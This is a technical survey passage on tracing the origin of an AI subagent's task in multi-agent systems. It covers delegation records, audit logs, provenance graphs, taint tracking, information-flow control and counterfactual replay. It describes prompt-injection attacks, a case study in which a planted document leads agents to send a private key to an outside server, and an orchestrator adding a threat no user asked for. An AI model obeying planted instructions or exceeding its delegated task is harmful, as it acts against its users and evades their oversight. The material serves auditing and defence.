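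A record can also include a reference to the principal's original consent and a short summary of the task, which is the closest these tokens come to stating an objective. Liu and colleagues give the example of delegating an inventory check for a single item. A summary of C's brief could omit the threat and the 15 per cent, and a signature would prove only that nobody had changed the summary since it was signed. The delegation record should therefore also link to the exact brief.

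Liu and colleagues recommend that both the delegating agent and the authorization server sign the record. A compromised server then can't forge a delegation alone, and the agent's operator can't easily deny one later. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a similar signature from each agent as it joins the chain. In practice the scaffold will usually hold the signing key, so a valid signature shows that the orchestrator's software issued the delegation, but not why the model decided to delegate.

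The authorization server can also pause and ask the user to approve a delegation, for example when an agent is new or the action is risky. Suppose the server had asked the manager whether C could email the supplier. If the request had included only the summary, the manager would probably have said yes, and the company would have a signed approval for an email whose contents the manager knew nothing about. If it had included the full brief, the manager could have stopped the threat before C sent it. So the company should keep the text the manager saw along with the approval.

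These proposals are at an early stage. The drafts by Prasad, Liu, McGuinness and their co-authors are all individual submissions, which anyone may make to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops OAuth. A related working-group document, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026), is much further along, and by August 2026 it was awaiting final editing as a proposed standard. It sets out how to carry a user's identity from one organisation's authorization server to another's but, according to Liu and colleagues, does not define a format for the delegation history. For now, a company that wants that history has to agree a format with its partners.

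### Why an agent's own log is weak evidence

Suppose you ask an agent to book a cheap flight. It contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and you end up with a business-class ticket you can't cancel. Each of the three companies has its own log and a reason to blame someone else for the mistake. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) use this example in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* to explain why agents need an auditing system that doesn't depend on trusting any one of them. They published a first draft in May 2026 and a revision in September.

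They propose that the user's software, the agents and the outside services each record their own part, using a shared identifier to connect the records. There are four types:

| Record | What it captures | Supply case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, approvals and messages between agents | The manager's request and C's brief |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with what scope and limits | The orchestrator lets C send email for half an hour |
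| Authorization transition | A change in what someone may do | The manager approves email access |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, recorded where it took effect | The mail server accepts C's email |

The interaction record is the most useful one for finding the source of an objective. With it, an auditor could compare the manager's sentence with C's brief and see that the threat appears only in the brief. The example delegation record in the draft has fields for the two agents, the scope and the expiry time, but none for the task.

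An agent's own log can be good for finding bugs, but it is weak evidence in a dispute because whoever runs the agent can usually edit the log, delete entries or add backdated ones. Signing the entries doesn't solve this if the same party holds the key, since that party can sign the altered version too. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore keep the audit store separate from the agent and compare its contents with records from the services the agent called. Their September draft adds the option of letting each agent run its own store, which is simpler but requires more trust in the agent's operator.

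They also use two technical safeguards, attestation and a transparency log. Attestation helps establish whether a record is authentic by tying it to evidence about the system that produced it, including which software was running and how the operator had configured it. If the purchasing company claims that its standard scaffold wrote C's brief to the log, attestation can help show that the standard scaffold was running rather than a modified copy.

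A transparency log is used to check whether a record existed as claimed. Its operator can add entries but not rewrite them, and the log issues a receipt for each one. If the company registered C's brief on Monday and the supplier complained on Wednesday, the company couldn't later substitute a politer brief without contradicting the receipt. The log also gives every reader the same history, so the company can't show one version to the supplier and another to a court.

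Registration and attestation may each fill a gap that the other leaves. A company could fabricate a brief and register it, and the log would preserve the forgery. Attestation would make such a forgery harder. It wouldn't stop the company from deleting a genuine brief, but a receipt would show that the brief had existed. Neither safeguard helps if the company never recorded the brief. And if the orchestrator wrote "the manager wants us to be tough", an attested and registered record would prove that it wrote this, but not that the manager wanted it.

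A company can use a transparency log without publishing its briefs by registering a hash of each one, a short code computed from the text. Altering the text changes the code, so anyone who later receives the brief can recompute the code and compare it with the registered one. The company still has to keep the brief somewhere, because the text can't be recovered from the hash. Registering a hash also reveals that some interaction took place at a certain time, which may be sensitive.

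Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that their design doesn't solve: a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion between all the parties, and the alignment of the model behind the agent. Progress towards a standard has been slow. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the subject, arguing that existing logs and authorization systems could not be combined to show who initiated an action and under which authority. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. The September draft, like the May one, is an individual submission.

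### The manager's authority and the threat

With all these records, the gateway would correctly attribute the threat to the manager's delegation, because C's authority to send email came from the manager through the orchestrator. That attribution would not mean that the threat originated with the manager.

The gateway does not infer intent. If a malicious document steers an agent into an action that its user never wanted, the gateway still attributes the action to the user's delegation, because the agent used that authority to perform it. The gateway can flag a new use of a delegation, such as sharing data outside the company for the first time without a fresh approval. C's email might well trigger that flag, but a polite email to the supplier would trigger it too, since the gateway doesn't read the text.

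A narrower permission would help only partly. The company could limit C to one recipient and one email, and a simple policy check would enforce both limits. A permission that allows negotiation but forbids threats is much harder to enforce, because the check would have to judge the email's content. The O'Reilly article on delegation between agents, whose author is developing a protocol for the problem, argues that an authorisation should include its purpose. Permission to read a report to brief the finance director would then not cover reading it to send figures to an outside service. But if C's permission had included the purpose "renew the contract for less than last year", the threat would arguably have served that purpose, so recording it would not settle whether C had permission to make the threat.

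The authority record is still useful to the supplier because it shows which company has to answer for the email, whoever or whatever first suggested the threat. The company's investigator can also use it to identify which run to examine and whose request to compare with C's brief. To find out how the threat got into that brief, the investigator has to examine the texts that the orchestrator read before writing it.

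## Working back from a subagent's task to the text behind it

An investigator who has C's exact brief and a record of what the orchestrator read can search backwards for the source of each part of the brief. The main difficulty is that the orchestrator probably read much more than it used.

### The backward search

The search depends on two sets of records: which step produced each text, and which texts each step had in its context. It works like this:

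1. Split the brief into clauses that could have come from different places.
2. For each clause, find the model call that wrote it.
3. List every text in that call's context. Add the model itself, which may have produced the clause unprompted.
4. Set aside any text that could not have supplied or prompted the clause.
5. Look up where each remaining text came from. Stop at a human message, a system prompt, a schedule (a timer that starts a run) or an outside document, and record it as a possible origin. If another step wrote the text, go to that step and repeat from 3.
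6. If there is no record of where a text came from, stop and record a gap.

The search always ends because each move leads to an earlier step. If C had started its own subagent, the search would go from that subagent's brief to C's context, which includes C's own brief, and from there to the orchestrator.

If nothing records which step wrote the memory note, the investigator can conclude only that the path may go back further than the note, not that the objective originated there.

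### The number and the threat

Suppose the developer's line was "Bargain hard on price", and B's report happened to mention that the old contract charges 15 per cent for late payment. The first pass of the search would then give these results:

| Text in the orchestrator's context | "15 per cent" | The threat to leave | Where the text came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | No match | No match | A human message |
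| Developer's system prompt | No match | Could have prompted it | A system prompt |
| Memory note | No match | Could have prompted it | An earlier session |
| A's report | Recommends this discount | Nearly the same words | A, which read the advice column |
| B's report | Gives this late-payment charge | No match | B, which read the old contract |

Two reports contain the number, but one gives it as a late-payment charge, an unlikely source for a discount, so the discount probably came from A's report. In A's context, the figure appears as a discount only in the advice column, an outside document, so the search stops there. The path runs from the column to A's report to C's brief.

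The threat is harder to trace. A's report has the closest wording, but the developer's line and the memory note could each have led the orchestrator to threaten the supplier, even though neither contains a threat. The orchestrator's model could also have produced the threat without any of these texts. That leaves four candidates, and nothing in the record distinguishes the developer's line from the other three, although that line was the one that mattered in the imagined reruns of this case.

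### Building a graph to search

Span trees contain only some of the links needed for this search, so researchers have built graphs that connect each step to its input and output texts.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) records the links as the system runs. It extends the W3C's PROV standard with entries for prompts, responses, model calls and tool runs. A developer adds a one-line marker to each tool's code to save the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the model saves each prompt and response, and the model's name and settings. The software then links each tool run to the model calls that informed it.

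Souza and colleagues demonstrated this on a workflow that imitates one under development for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An agent chooses the settings for each layer, partly on the basis of its earlier choices. A query can start from a surprising choice and retrieve the prompt behind it, or follow the links back to the original sensor readings. The demonstration included no accuracy figures. A bad choice at layer 1,000 could have 999 earlier choices in its ancestry, and the graph doesn't show which of them caused the problem.

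If nobody added recording code before the run, an investigator has to rebuild the links from ordinary logs. AgentTrails, a prototype by Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), does this in stages. It first looks for exact evidence, such as a file name or web address that one tool returned and a later call used. It then looks for weaker evidence, such as shared values or search terms, and stores these matches only as candidates. Finally, a language model suggests corrections, and the software rejects any that refer to nonexistent items or run backwards in time.

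AgentTrails keeps exact, candidate and model-suggested links distinct. If A had saved its quotes to a file and C had opened that file, the link would be exact. The 15 per cent in C's brief would produce only candidate links, one to A's report and one to B's. Wu and colleagues have marked the 234 correct links in ten traces by hand, but so far they describe the results only as promising.

A third approach is to restrict what each step can read. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, call this execution lineage. Each step declares its inputs in advance and cannot read anything else. The software computes an identity for each step v:

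k(v) = h(specification of v, inputs to v, identities of the steps just before v)

Here h is a hash function. If the advice column changes, A's identity changes, and so does the identity of every later step that depends on A. All other steps keep their identities, and the software can reuse their stored results.

Rosen and Rosen, of the software company ThruWire, tested this on a policy memo about telehealth. They updated an unrelated file about staff recruitment, so the memo should have stayed the same. An ordinary agent rewrote the memo in all three runs and added recruitment material in two. When they told the agent which file had changed, it added recruitment material in all three runs. The lineage system left the memo unchanged in all three.

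This is a small test of document updates, not of tracing, but it suggests a way to make tracing easier. If the step that writes C's brief could read only the manager's request and B's report, the investigator could rule out the advice column without comparing any wording. However, someone has to lay out the steps beforehand, so this design is a poor fit for an orchestrator that decides during the run whether to start C.

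Some graphs use the order of events as a substitute for influence. In *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, Aryan and Ekaputra link each action by a coding agent to the action immediately before it and call the result a causal chain. Answering a "why" question takes a median of about 13 milliseconds, but Aryan and Ekaputra have not yet measured whether the answers are right. If B had finished just before the orchestrator wrote C's brief, such a chain would trace the brief back to B, which would be correct as a timeline but would explain the threat poorly.

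### Adding the operating system's records

Agents can also influence each other through files, without exchanging a message. *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection* (Wei, Shen and colleagues) describes MAScope, a design that covers such cases by combining the agents' records with the operating system's log of processes, files and network connections. It matches the two by time and by shared identifiers such as process numbers and file paths.

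In MAScope's one case study, a web agent downloads a configuration document, a code agent reads the document and then edits a script, and a third agent runs the script. Each step looks routine, but the operating system's log records the script reading a private key and sending it to an outside server, and the combined graph links this to the downloaded document. MAScope raises an alert if the actions depart from the user's instruction, if sensitive data leaves the system, or if an agent acts outside its role.

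*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from a team that overlaps with MAScope's, reports testing a similar system, AScope, on ten multi-agent attacks. AScope found 55 of the 72 agents, files and other items involved, with two false alarms. It recovered only 13 of the 23 complete attack paths and reported three false ones, partly because it tends to merge paths that meet at the same item. The path score is more relevant to finding an origin, since an investigator can identify every item involved and still not know which one the instruction came from.

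The same researchers also ran AScope without operating-system records on 645 runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. AScope caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks, but it also flagged 81 of the 357 runs in which the attack had failed. An existing detector caught the same number of attacks with 35 false alarms. Like the investigator with the advice column, AScope had trouble distinguishing an agent that had merely read the attacker's text from one that had carried out the attack.

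AScope's check against the user's instruction infers what the user wanted from the user's first request and the agent's declared plan. If the orchestrator's plan already included the threat, the check might treat the threat as part of the task. An investigator would do better to compare C's brief with the manager's sentence alone. Even then, a mismatch would show that something had been added but not where it came from.

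### Why the context contains too many suspects

All of these graphs can record that a text was available to a model, but not whether the model used it. The number of possible sources grows quickly as the search goes back. Suppose each model call has ten texts in its context, five of them written by other model calls. The search finds 10 texts at the first step back, 50 more at the second and 250 more at the third, for a total of 310. Real contexts overlap, so the total is smaller, but it can still be far more than anyone wants to read.

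The list can also be too short. Wang and colleagues note that recorded use covers only texts and other stored items, so it leaves out anything the model learned in training.

### Comparing the wording

The cheapest way to shorten the list is to check which texts resemble the clause. NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ghost in the Agent*, does this for completed runs. It looks for text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, that has reached a consequential action, such as sending an email. It makes four comparisons, starting with the cheapest:

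- It looks for a random code that it attached to the source when the agent first read it.
- It measures shared wording: the length of the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, divided by the length of the shorter text.
- It uses a language model's numerical representations of the two texts to measure how similar they are in meaning.
- It splits a long source into passages and compares each one separately, since one sentence of advice can get lost in a whole web page.

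In the second comparison, "demand 15 per cent or walk away" from the advice column and "ask for 15 per cent off or we walk away" from C's brief share six words in the same order, "15 per cent or walk away". The shorter text has seven words, so the score is 6/7, or 0.86. NeuroTaint's usual threshold is only 0.15, because the text that reaches an action is often short. At that threshold, a six-word text needs just one word in common with the source.

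If none of the four comparisons finds a match, NeuroTaint uses a language model to judge whether the source influenced the action. Cai, Wen and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the untrusted source was supposed to affect the action. The table groups these scenarios by the evidence needed to connect the source to the action.

| Evidence needed | Scenarios | Found |
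|---|---|---|
| Attached code | 15 | 15 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| Match with one passage of a long source | 15 | 15 |
| A model's judgement | 40 | 37 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 connections and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios. Most of the misses involved text that agents had paraphrased several times. Most of the false alarms came from scenarios where the output was on the same topic as the source or the model could have already known the information. These false alarms matter for the supply case because advice to threaten to walk away is common in writing about negotiation, so the model could have produced it without the column even if the two match closely.

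Recall on this benchmark depends partly on how often the agent follows the planted text, because the researchers labelled each scenario by how they had designed it, not by what the agent did in each run. When they replaced the small model they had used as the agent with Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 94 to 55 per cent. They suggest that the stronger model often ignored the planted text, which left less for NeuroTaint to find.

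Somebody has to add the attached code before the agent reads the text, so it can't help with a run that has already finished. The code also slightly changes what the agent reads.

### Asking a model which text mattered

A source can change what an agent does without leaving any words behind. For these cases, NeuroTaint gives a language model two versions of the agent's history, one of which has the suspected source replaced with a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found". It asks the model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. This method accounts for the 37 of 40 in the last row of the table.

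The judging model predicts the agent's behavior without rerunning it, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate. This prediction is a quick way to choose which sources to check with an actual rerun.

NeuroTaint would probably misidentify the source of the threat in the supply case. It asks the model only when the text comparisons find nothing, and here the advice column matches closely, so it would name the column and stop. It also counts only tool results as sources, so it would never consider the developer's system prompt. An investigator who borrows the method should ask the model about every text in the context, including the system prompt, even after finding a good match.

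Removing one text at a time can also make two texts that contributed to the threat look irrelevant. If the developer's line and the memory note would each have been enough to produce the threat, the orchestrator would still have made it with either one removed. The investigator has to remove both together to see that they mattered.

### Labels that travel with the data

A system can label each piece of data with its source and carry the label along as agents use it, instead of comparing texts afterwards. This is information-flow control, an older method from computer security. Designers of agent systems use it mainly to block prompt injections, but the labels can also help an investigator trace a subagent's task to its source.

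CaMeL, a 2025 design, keeps outside text away from the model that makes the plan. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model extracts values from untrusted documents. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a policy.

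If the purchasing tool worked this way, the 15 per cent would arrive at the email step with a label naming the advice column. The column could not have added a threat to the plan, because the planning model would never have read it. If the threat was in the plan, it must have come from the planning model or from something that model was allowed to read, which leaves far fewer sources to check.

Fides, built at Microsoft by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), is more flexible. It labels data as trusted or untrusted, and as secret or public. When a tool returns something that would change the label on the planner's context, Fides stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or use a second model, which has no tools, to extract an answer in a fixed format.

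In the supply case, the orchestrator could ask for the lowest quote as a number. A numeric answer couldn't contain the column's advice about walking away, but it could contain a recommended discount of 15. If a policy then treated plain numbers as safe and cleared their labels, the discount's link to the column would be lost. The system should log every label it clears, along with the original value and its source.

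Fides stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Costa and colleagues also tested planners without policy checks, and attacks succeeded against all of them, including Fides. These results are strong evidence that labels can block attacks, but they don't measure how well labels identify a source.

Cai, Wen and colleagues used Fides for comparison in NeuroTaint's benchmark. It flagged 108 of the 200 scenarios in which the source was supposed to affect the action, and 106 of the 200 in which it wasn't, so a flag carried almost no information about influence. The comparison is a little unfair, because Costa and colleagues designed Fides to stop risky actions. A path from an untrusted source is a good enough reason to stop an action, but a poor reason to name the source as an origin.

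### Why labels spread

When a model reads several labelled texts, the software can't see which of them affected the output. The cautious rule is to give the output all of their labels:

labels(output) = labels(text 1) ∪ labels(text 2) ∪ … ∪ labels(text n)

By this rule, C's brief would carry labels for the developer's prompt, the manager's request, the memory note, the old contract and every page that A read. An investigator would have the same list of possible sources as before. Labels shorten that list only when the system also keeps some texts out of the context, as CaMeL and Fides do.

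The labels also accumulate. While A's report is in the orchestrator's context, everything the orchestrator writes carries the web pages' labels, even a brief asking another subagent to book a meeting room. That subagent's answer carries them too. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive for the agent to do its work.

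In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how the arrangement of agents affects this spread. They simulated tasks of 20 tool calls without using a language model. Certain calls introduced a "sensitive" label, and any agent that received the label kept it. They measured the share of calls that either introduced the label or were made by an agent that already had it.

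With five working agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central orchestrator raised this share by about five percentage points over an ideal layout, in which agents communicated directly and only where the task required it. Arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about three points. Across the nine fixed layouts tested, those with more direct connections had much less spread (a rank correlation of −0.96). The centralized layout, which is the one an orchestrator with subagents uses, does badly because the orchestrator picks up labels from messages it only passes along.

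Direct connections would reduce the spread but create more links to record and monitor. Gregory and colleagues also found that confining the sensitive tools to a few agents can help. Even the ideal layout had some spread.

Another option is to pass on only the labels of texts that seem to have influenced the output. This shortens the list, but the labels are only as accurate as the judgement about which texts had influence. An investigator should treat them as inferred links, not recorded ones.

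### Summaries that replace the original

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run approaches the limit, many scaffolds have a model summarise the earlier part of the conversation, then replace that part with the summary. If this happens before the orchestrator writes C's brief, A's report may no longer be in the orchestrator's context. In that case, the investigator will find only the summary and won't be able to trace the brief back to the report unless the scaffold recorded what the summary replaced.

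A summary can also attribute an instruction to the wrong person. Suppose it reads, "The user wants 15 per cent off and is prepared to change supplier." The manager never said this, but an investigator who accepts the sentence will trace the instruction to the manager. The investigator should end the search only on finding the manager's actual message.

To let the search cross a summary, the scaffold should store:

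- the summary as a separate text with its own identifier
- the model call that wrote it, including the instructions for summarising
- the identifiers of all the messages it replaced, in order
- the exact text of those messages, or the address where the company keeps it
- the point in the run at which the summary took over

The instructions for summarising belong on the list because they can introduce new content. If a scaffold includes an instruction to summarise "the user's goals and negotiating position", the summary is likely to contain a negotiating position even if the user never stated one.

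These records make the summary an ordinary step in the graph, with the old messages, possibly hundreds of them, as its inputs. The scaffold can make the search easier by asking the summarising model to cite a message for each sentence. The model may cite the wrong message, but the investigator can check each citation by comparing the sentence with the message it cites. If a sentence resembles none of the original messages, the summarising model may have added it.

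### Memory notes that outlive the session

A memory note can separate an instruction from its source by months. In the supply case, the note about a supplier that gave way under pressure might come from the orchestrator's own conclusion after an earlier negotiation, a colleague's chat message, or a line on a web page, and it could read the same in each case.

NeuroTaint handles this by saving the source labels with the note and restoring them when an agent reads it. It missed two of the 30 benchmark scenarios in which information passed between sessions or agents. Of the frameworks tested, it did worst on Mem0, a library for agent memory, where it found seven of ten connections. Saved labels preserve the link between the note and its sources, but someone still has to judge whether the note affected the later action.

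Wang and colleagues recommend recording where each note came from, when it was written and by which agent, what evidence supported it, how the agent transformed that evidence, and how the note has changed since. They also recommend distinguishing direct observations from inferences. For example, an agent might observe that "the supplier cut its price after our second email" and infer that "this supplier responds to pressure." The orchestrator may treat both as facts.

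The scaffold also needs a record each time an agent reads a note. The record should include the query that retrieved the note, the other notes retrieved with it, and the exact version the agent saw. Agents update their notes, so if the orchestrator revised the note after the renewal, the current text may not be what it read when it wrote C's brief. When an agent merges two notes, the new one should link to both old ones.

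With these records, the search can continue into the earlier session. Suppose it ends at a message from last year in which another manager wrote, "Tell them we'll leave." That message may be the origin of the threat, although its author was dealing with a different supplier and had no part in this renewal.

This works only if the old session's records still exist. If a company deletes traces after a year but keeps memory notes indefinitely, its oldest notes will be the hardest to trace. The company should keep the source text behind a note at least until agents can no longer read the note and it has deleted the traces of every run that used the note.

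## Testing a suspected source by rerunning the system

The backward search left four possible sources of the threat in C's brief. The logs don't show which one mattered, because they don't record what the orchestrator would have written if one of them had been missing. The engineers test each source by counterfactual replay. For the memory note, for example, they restore the system to an earlier point, remove the note and let the orchestrator write the brief again.

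Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should test that claim by rerunning the system, or use an estimator validated against such tests.

Some methods with "counterfactual" in their description don't rerun the system. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict how a corrected run would end, and calls this approach "counterfactual-inspired".

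### An agent run as a causal model

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes CAR, an open-source tool that finds the step that made an agent fail. In the paper's example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call caused the harm, but the agent had decided to make it one step earlier.

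CAR represents a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here aₖ is the agent's action at step k, such as a tool call, and oₖ is the result that comes back. The state sₖ is everything the agent uses to choose an action: its system prompt, its tool descriptions and the messages so far. The outcome y is a score from 0 to 1, computed by a function that the user of CAR supplies. The model draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on the state, so the same state can lead to different actions.

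This makes the run a structural causal model, in which each item depends on earlier items and an experimenter can change one of them while leaving the rest of the machinery alone. CAR has five ways to do this:

| Operation | What changes at step k | Example from the supply case |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | Nothing, but the model chooses again | The orchestrator writes C's brief again |
| `do_action` | The action | Engineers substitute a polite brief and see what C sends |
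| `do_observation` | The result of a tool call | A's search returns its results without the advice column |
| `do_context` | The message history | The memory note disappears from the orchestrator's context |
| `do_policy` | The model, from this step onwards | A different model writes the brief |

Everything before step k stays as recorded, and the agent makes all later decisions afresh. CAR repeats each intervention many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. It reports a Wilson interval for each proportion, which is the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count. Wilson intervals work reasonably well for small samples. CAR also reports an interval for the difference from the original run, computed by repeatedly resampling the results.

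### The point of commitment

To find the decisive step, CAR applies `do_resample` to each step in turn. The size of the effect can be misleading, because redoing a step also redoes everything after it. Suppose B opens the old contract, the orchestrator writes C's brief, and C sends the email. The orchestrator includes a threat in 60 per cent of attempts, and C always follows its brief.

| Step redone | Later steps also redone | Runs with a threat | Drop from the original run |
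|---|---|---|---|
| B opens the contract | Writing the brief, sending the email | 60% | 40 points |
| The orchestrator writes the brief | Sending the email | 60% | 40 points |
| C sends the email | None | 100% | 0 points |

Opening the contract had nothing to do with the threat, but redoing it has just as large an effect as redoing the brief, because the orchestrator then writes the brief again and may leave the threat out. Shah solves this with the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero. Here, that step is writing the brief, since redoing later steps doesn't prevent the threat.

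The rule requires enough runs. With too few, the interval for the brief could include zero while the interval for B's step happened to exclude it, and the rule would then select B's step.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, look for something similar in the failed runs of coding agents. They restart the agent many times from different points in a run and estimate its chance of success from each. Their "point of no return" is the earliest point from which they are confident that this chance stays below 15 per cent.

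The point of commitment identifies the decision to include a threat, but goal provenance also requires finding the text that prompted that decision. The point of commitment can also miss the decision. If the note made the threat almost certain, the orchestrator would write the threat again nearly every time, and `do_resample` would show almost no effect at the step where the note had its influence, so testing the note requires `do_context`.

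### Shapley values

Some failures need two mistakes. If either one alone is harmless, correcting either one prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible and their effects add up to about 2. CAR divides the credit with Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. You add the steps one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that each step makes when it joins. For two steps, i and j:

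φᵢ = ½[v({i}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({i, j}) − v({j})]

Here v(S) is the probability of the bad outcome when the steps in the set S keep their recorded actions and the model chooses the others again. The steps' values add up to the difference in this probability between holding every step fixed and holding none. Longer runs have too many orderings of the steps to try them all, so CAR samples some at random and pairs each with its reverse to reduce noise.

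Shah tested CAR on synthetic causal models, which are small simulated runs whose true causes are known. In one, the second of three steps decided the outcome. CAR identified that step and found no significant effect from redoing the step after it. In another, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. CAR gave those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third step about 0. The values added up to 0.909, compared with a correct total of 1 − q² = 0.91, where q is the chance that a step goes wrong when the model redoes it.

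That total implies that q is 0.3, so we can check the answer by hand. The probability that both steps go wrong is 0.09 if the model redoes both, 0.3 if one keeps its recorded mistake, and 1 if both keep theirs. Each step's value should therefore be ½(0.30 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.30) = 0.455. Testing each step separately would give 0.91 for the earlier step, because redoing it also redoes the later one, and 0.70 for the later step. These add up to 1.61, far more than the true total of 0.91.

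These tests are good evidence that CAR calculates what it is supposed to. They don't show how well it works on real agents, whose runs are longer and have no planted answer to compare with.

### Changing the outcome from failure to objective

Shah built CAR to explain failures, but its outcome function can score anything, so an investigator can replace "the run failed" with "C's brief contains a threat to leave". Shah did not test this use, and it changes the method in several ways.

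The reruns become shorter because they can stop once the orchestrator has written the brief, before C is created and can email anyone. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which is about improving how agents manage their contexts, uses a similar comparison. It holds the run fixed up to one decision, edits only what the model can see, and samples the decision repeatedly from the original and edited versions, so later events in the run can't confuse the result.

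A program can easily search a brief for "15 per cent", but threats are harder to score, because "we may need to review our options" could be a threat or just a polite warning. Shah prefers outcomes that a simple rule can score, because a model acting as judge adds errors. If the engineers need a judge, they should write down what counts as a threat before the reruns start and hide from the judge which sources they removed.

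An objective also has no correct version that a researcher could swap in for a rerun. When a system fails a maths problem, the researcher can replace a wrong step with a right one, because the problem has a right answer. But the orchestrator's threats aren't necessarily an error, since the developer may have wanted them.

Finally, the threat and the 15 per cent need separate outcome functions. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that, in audits generally, different questions about the same action can need different answers. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) also looks beyond failures and tries to trace ordinary actions to influences such as stored memories and tool results, though it used only eight specially constructed runs.

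### Eighty reruns of the supply case

In the first version of the supply case, the developer's line about bargaining hard caused the threat. Suppose that in a new version the engineers suspect the web page and the memory note, so they keep the developer's line in every run. They restore the run to just before A's search and remove the page, the note, both or neither. A then writes a new report, and the orchestrator writes a new brief. The engineers repeat this 20 times for each combination.

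| Web page | Memory note | Briefs with a threat | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Removed | Present | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Present | Removed | 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| Removed | Removed | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |

The first row is a control, which is essential because a failed run can succeed when repeated without any change. *MASIF* (2026) reports that, for one multi-agent system solving maths problems, 42.1 per cent of failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged. Canale and Soulis (2026) build the control into the score in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark for models that diagnose agent failures. They replace one action and let the agent continue five times, then do the same with the original action and subtract the original's success rate from the replacement's. In the supply case, the orchestrator left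 out the threat in 2 of 20 runs with both sources present.

The Shapley formula works for sources as well as steps. Here v is the share of briefs with a threat when only the listed sources are present:

Page: ½(0.25 − 0.15) + ½(0.90 − 0.80) = 0.10

Note: ½(0.80 − 0.15) + ½(0.90 − 0.25) = 0.65

The two sources together account for 0.75, the rise from 0.15 with neither source to 0.90 with both. The remaining 0.15 might come from the developer's line, the orchestrator's model or anything else still in the context. Dividing it among them would take more reruns with more of these removed.

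Removing the note while keeping the page lowers the rate by 65 points (95 per cent interval about 35 to 81), which is strong evidence that the note affects the rate. The evidence for the page is weak, because removing it while keeping the note lowers the rate by 10 points, with an interval from a 13-point increase to a 33-point decrease. Using all 80 runs to estimate the page's Shapley value narrows the range to between −0.06 and 0.26, which still includes zero.

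So with 20 runs per combination, the engineers can't tell whether the page had any effect on the threat, and they can't rule out a fairly large one. If the true rates were 90 and 80 per cent, they would need about 200 runs with the page and 200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They can at least reuse the 80 briefs they have by scoring them for the number 15. That might well show a large effect for the page, since the wording came from it.

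The starting point of the reruns also matters, because the note was in the orchestrator's context from the beginning and might have influenced the brief that A received. Restoring the run to just before A's search keeps the original brief and misses that influence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that editing what an agent sees at a late point measures a direct effect, while measuring the total effect requires going back to before the suspected cause could act.

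Deleting a text also shortens the context, so the engineers can check whether length matters by substituting an irrelevant note of the same length. They can also keep the text and change only its apparent source. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) did this in 450 controlled tasks and found that a source's apparent authority alone affected how strongly models favoured an action. The same test would show the company whether the orchestrator follows haggling advice wherever it appears or mainly when a trusted subagent reports it.

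### When two sources would each be enough

Suppose instead that a threat had appeared in 18 of 20 runs with both sources, 18 with only the page, 18 with only the note, and 3 with neither. Removing either source alone would not change the count, because the other is enough, which is called overdetermination. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) note that removing combinations of texts can reveal redundancy that single removals miss.

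Shapley values help here by giving each source a share of ½(0.90 − 0.15) + ½(0.90 − 0.90) = 0.375. But suppose the threat needs both sources, so that it appears in 18 runs with both and only 3 runs of each other combination. Each source again gets 0.375, although the repair is different. The company has to remove both sources in the overdetermined case, but only one if the threat needs both. An investigator should therefore report the count for every combination as well as the shares.

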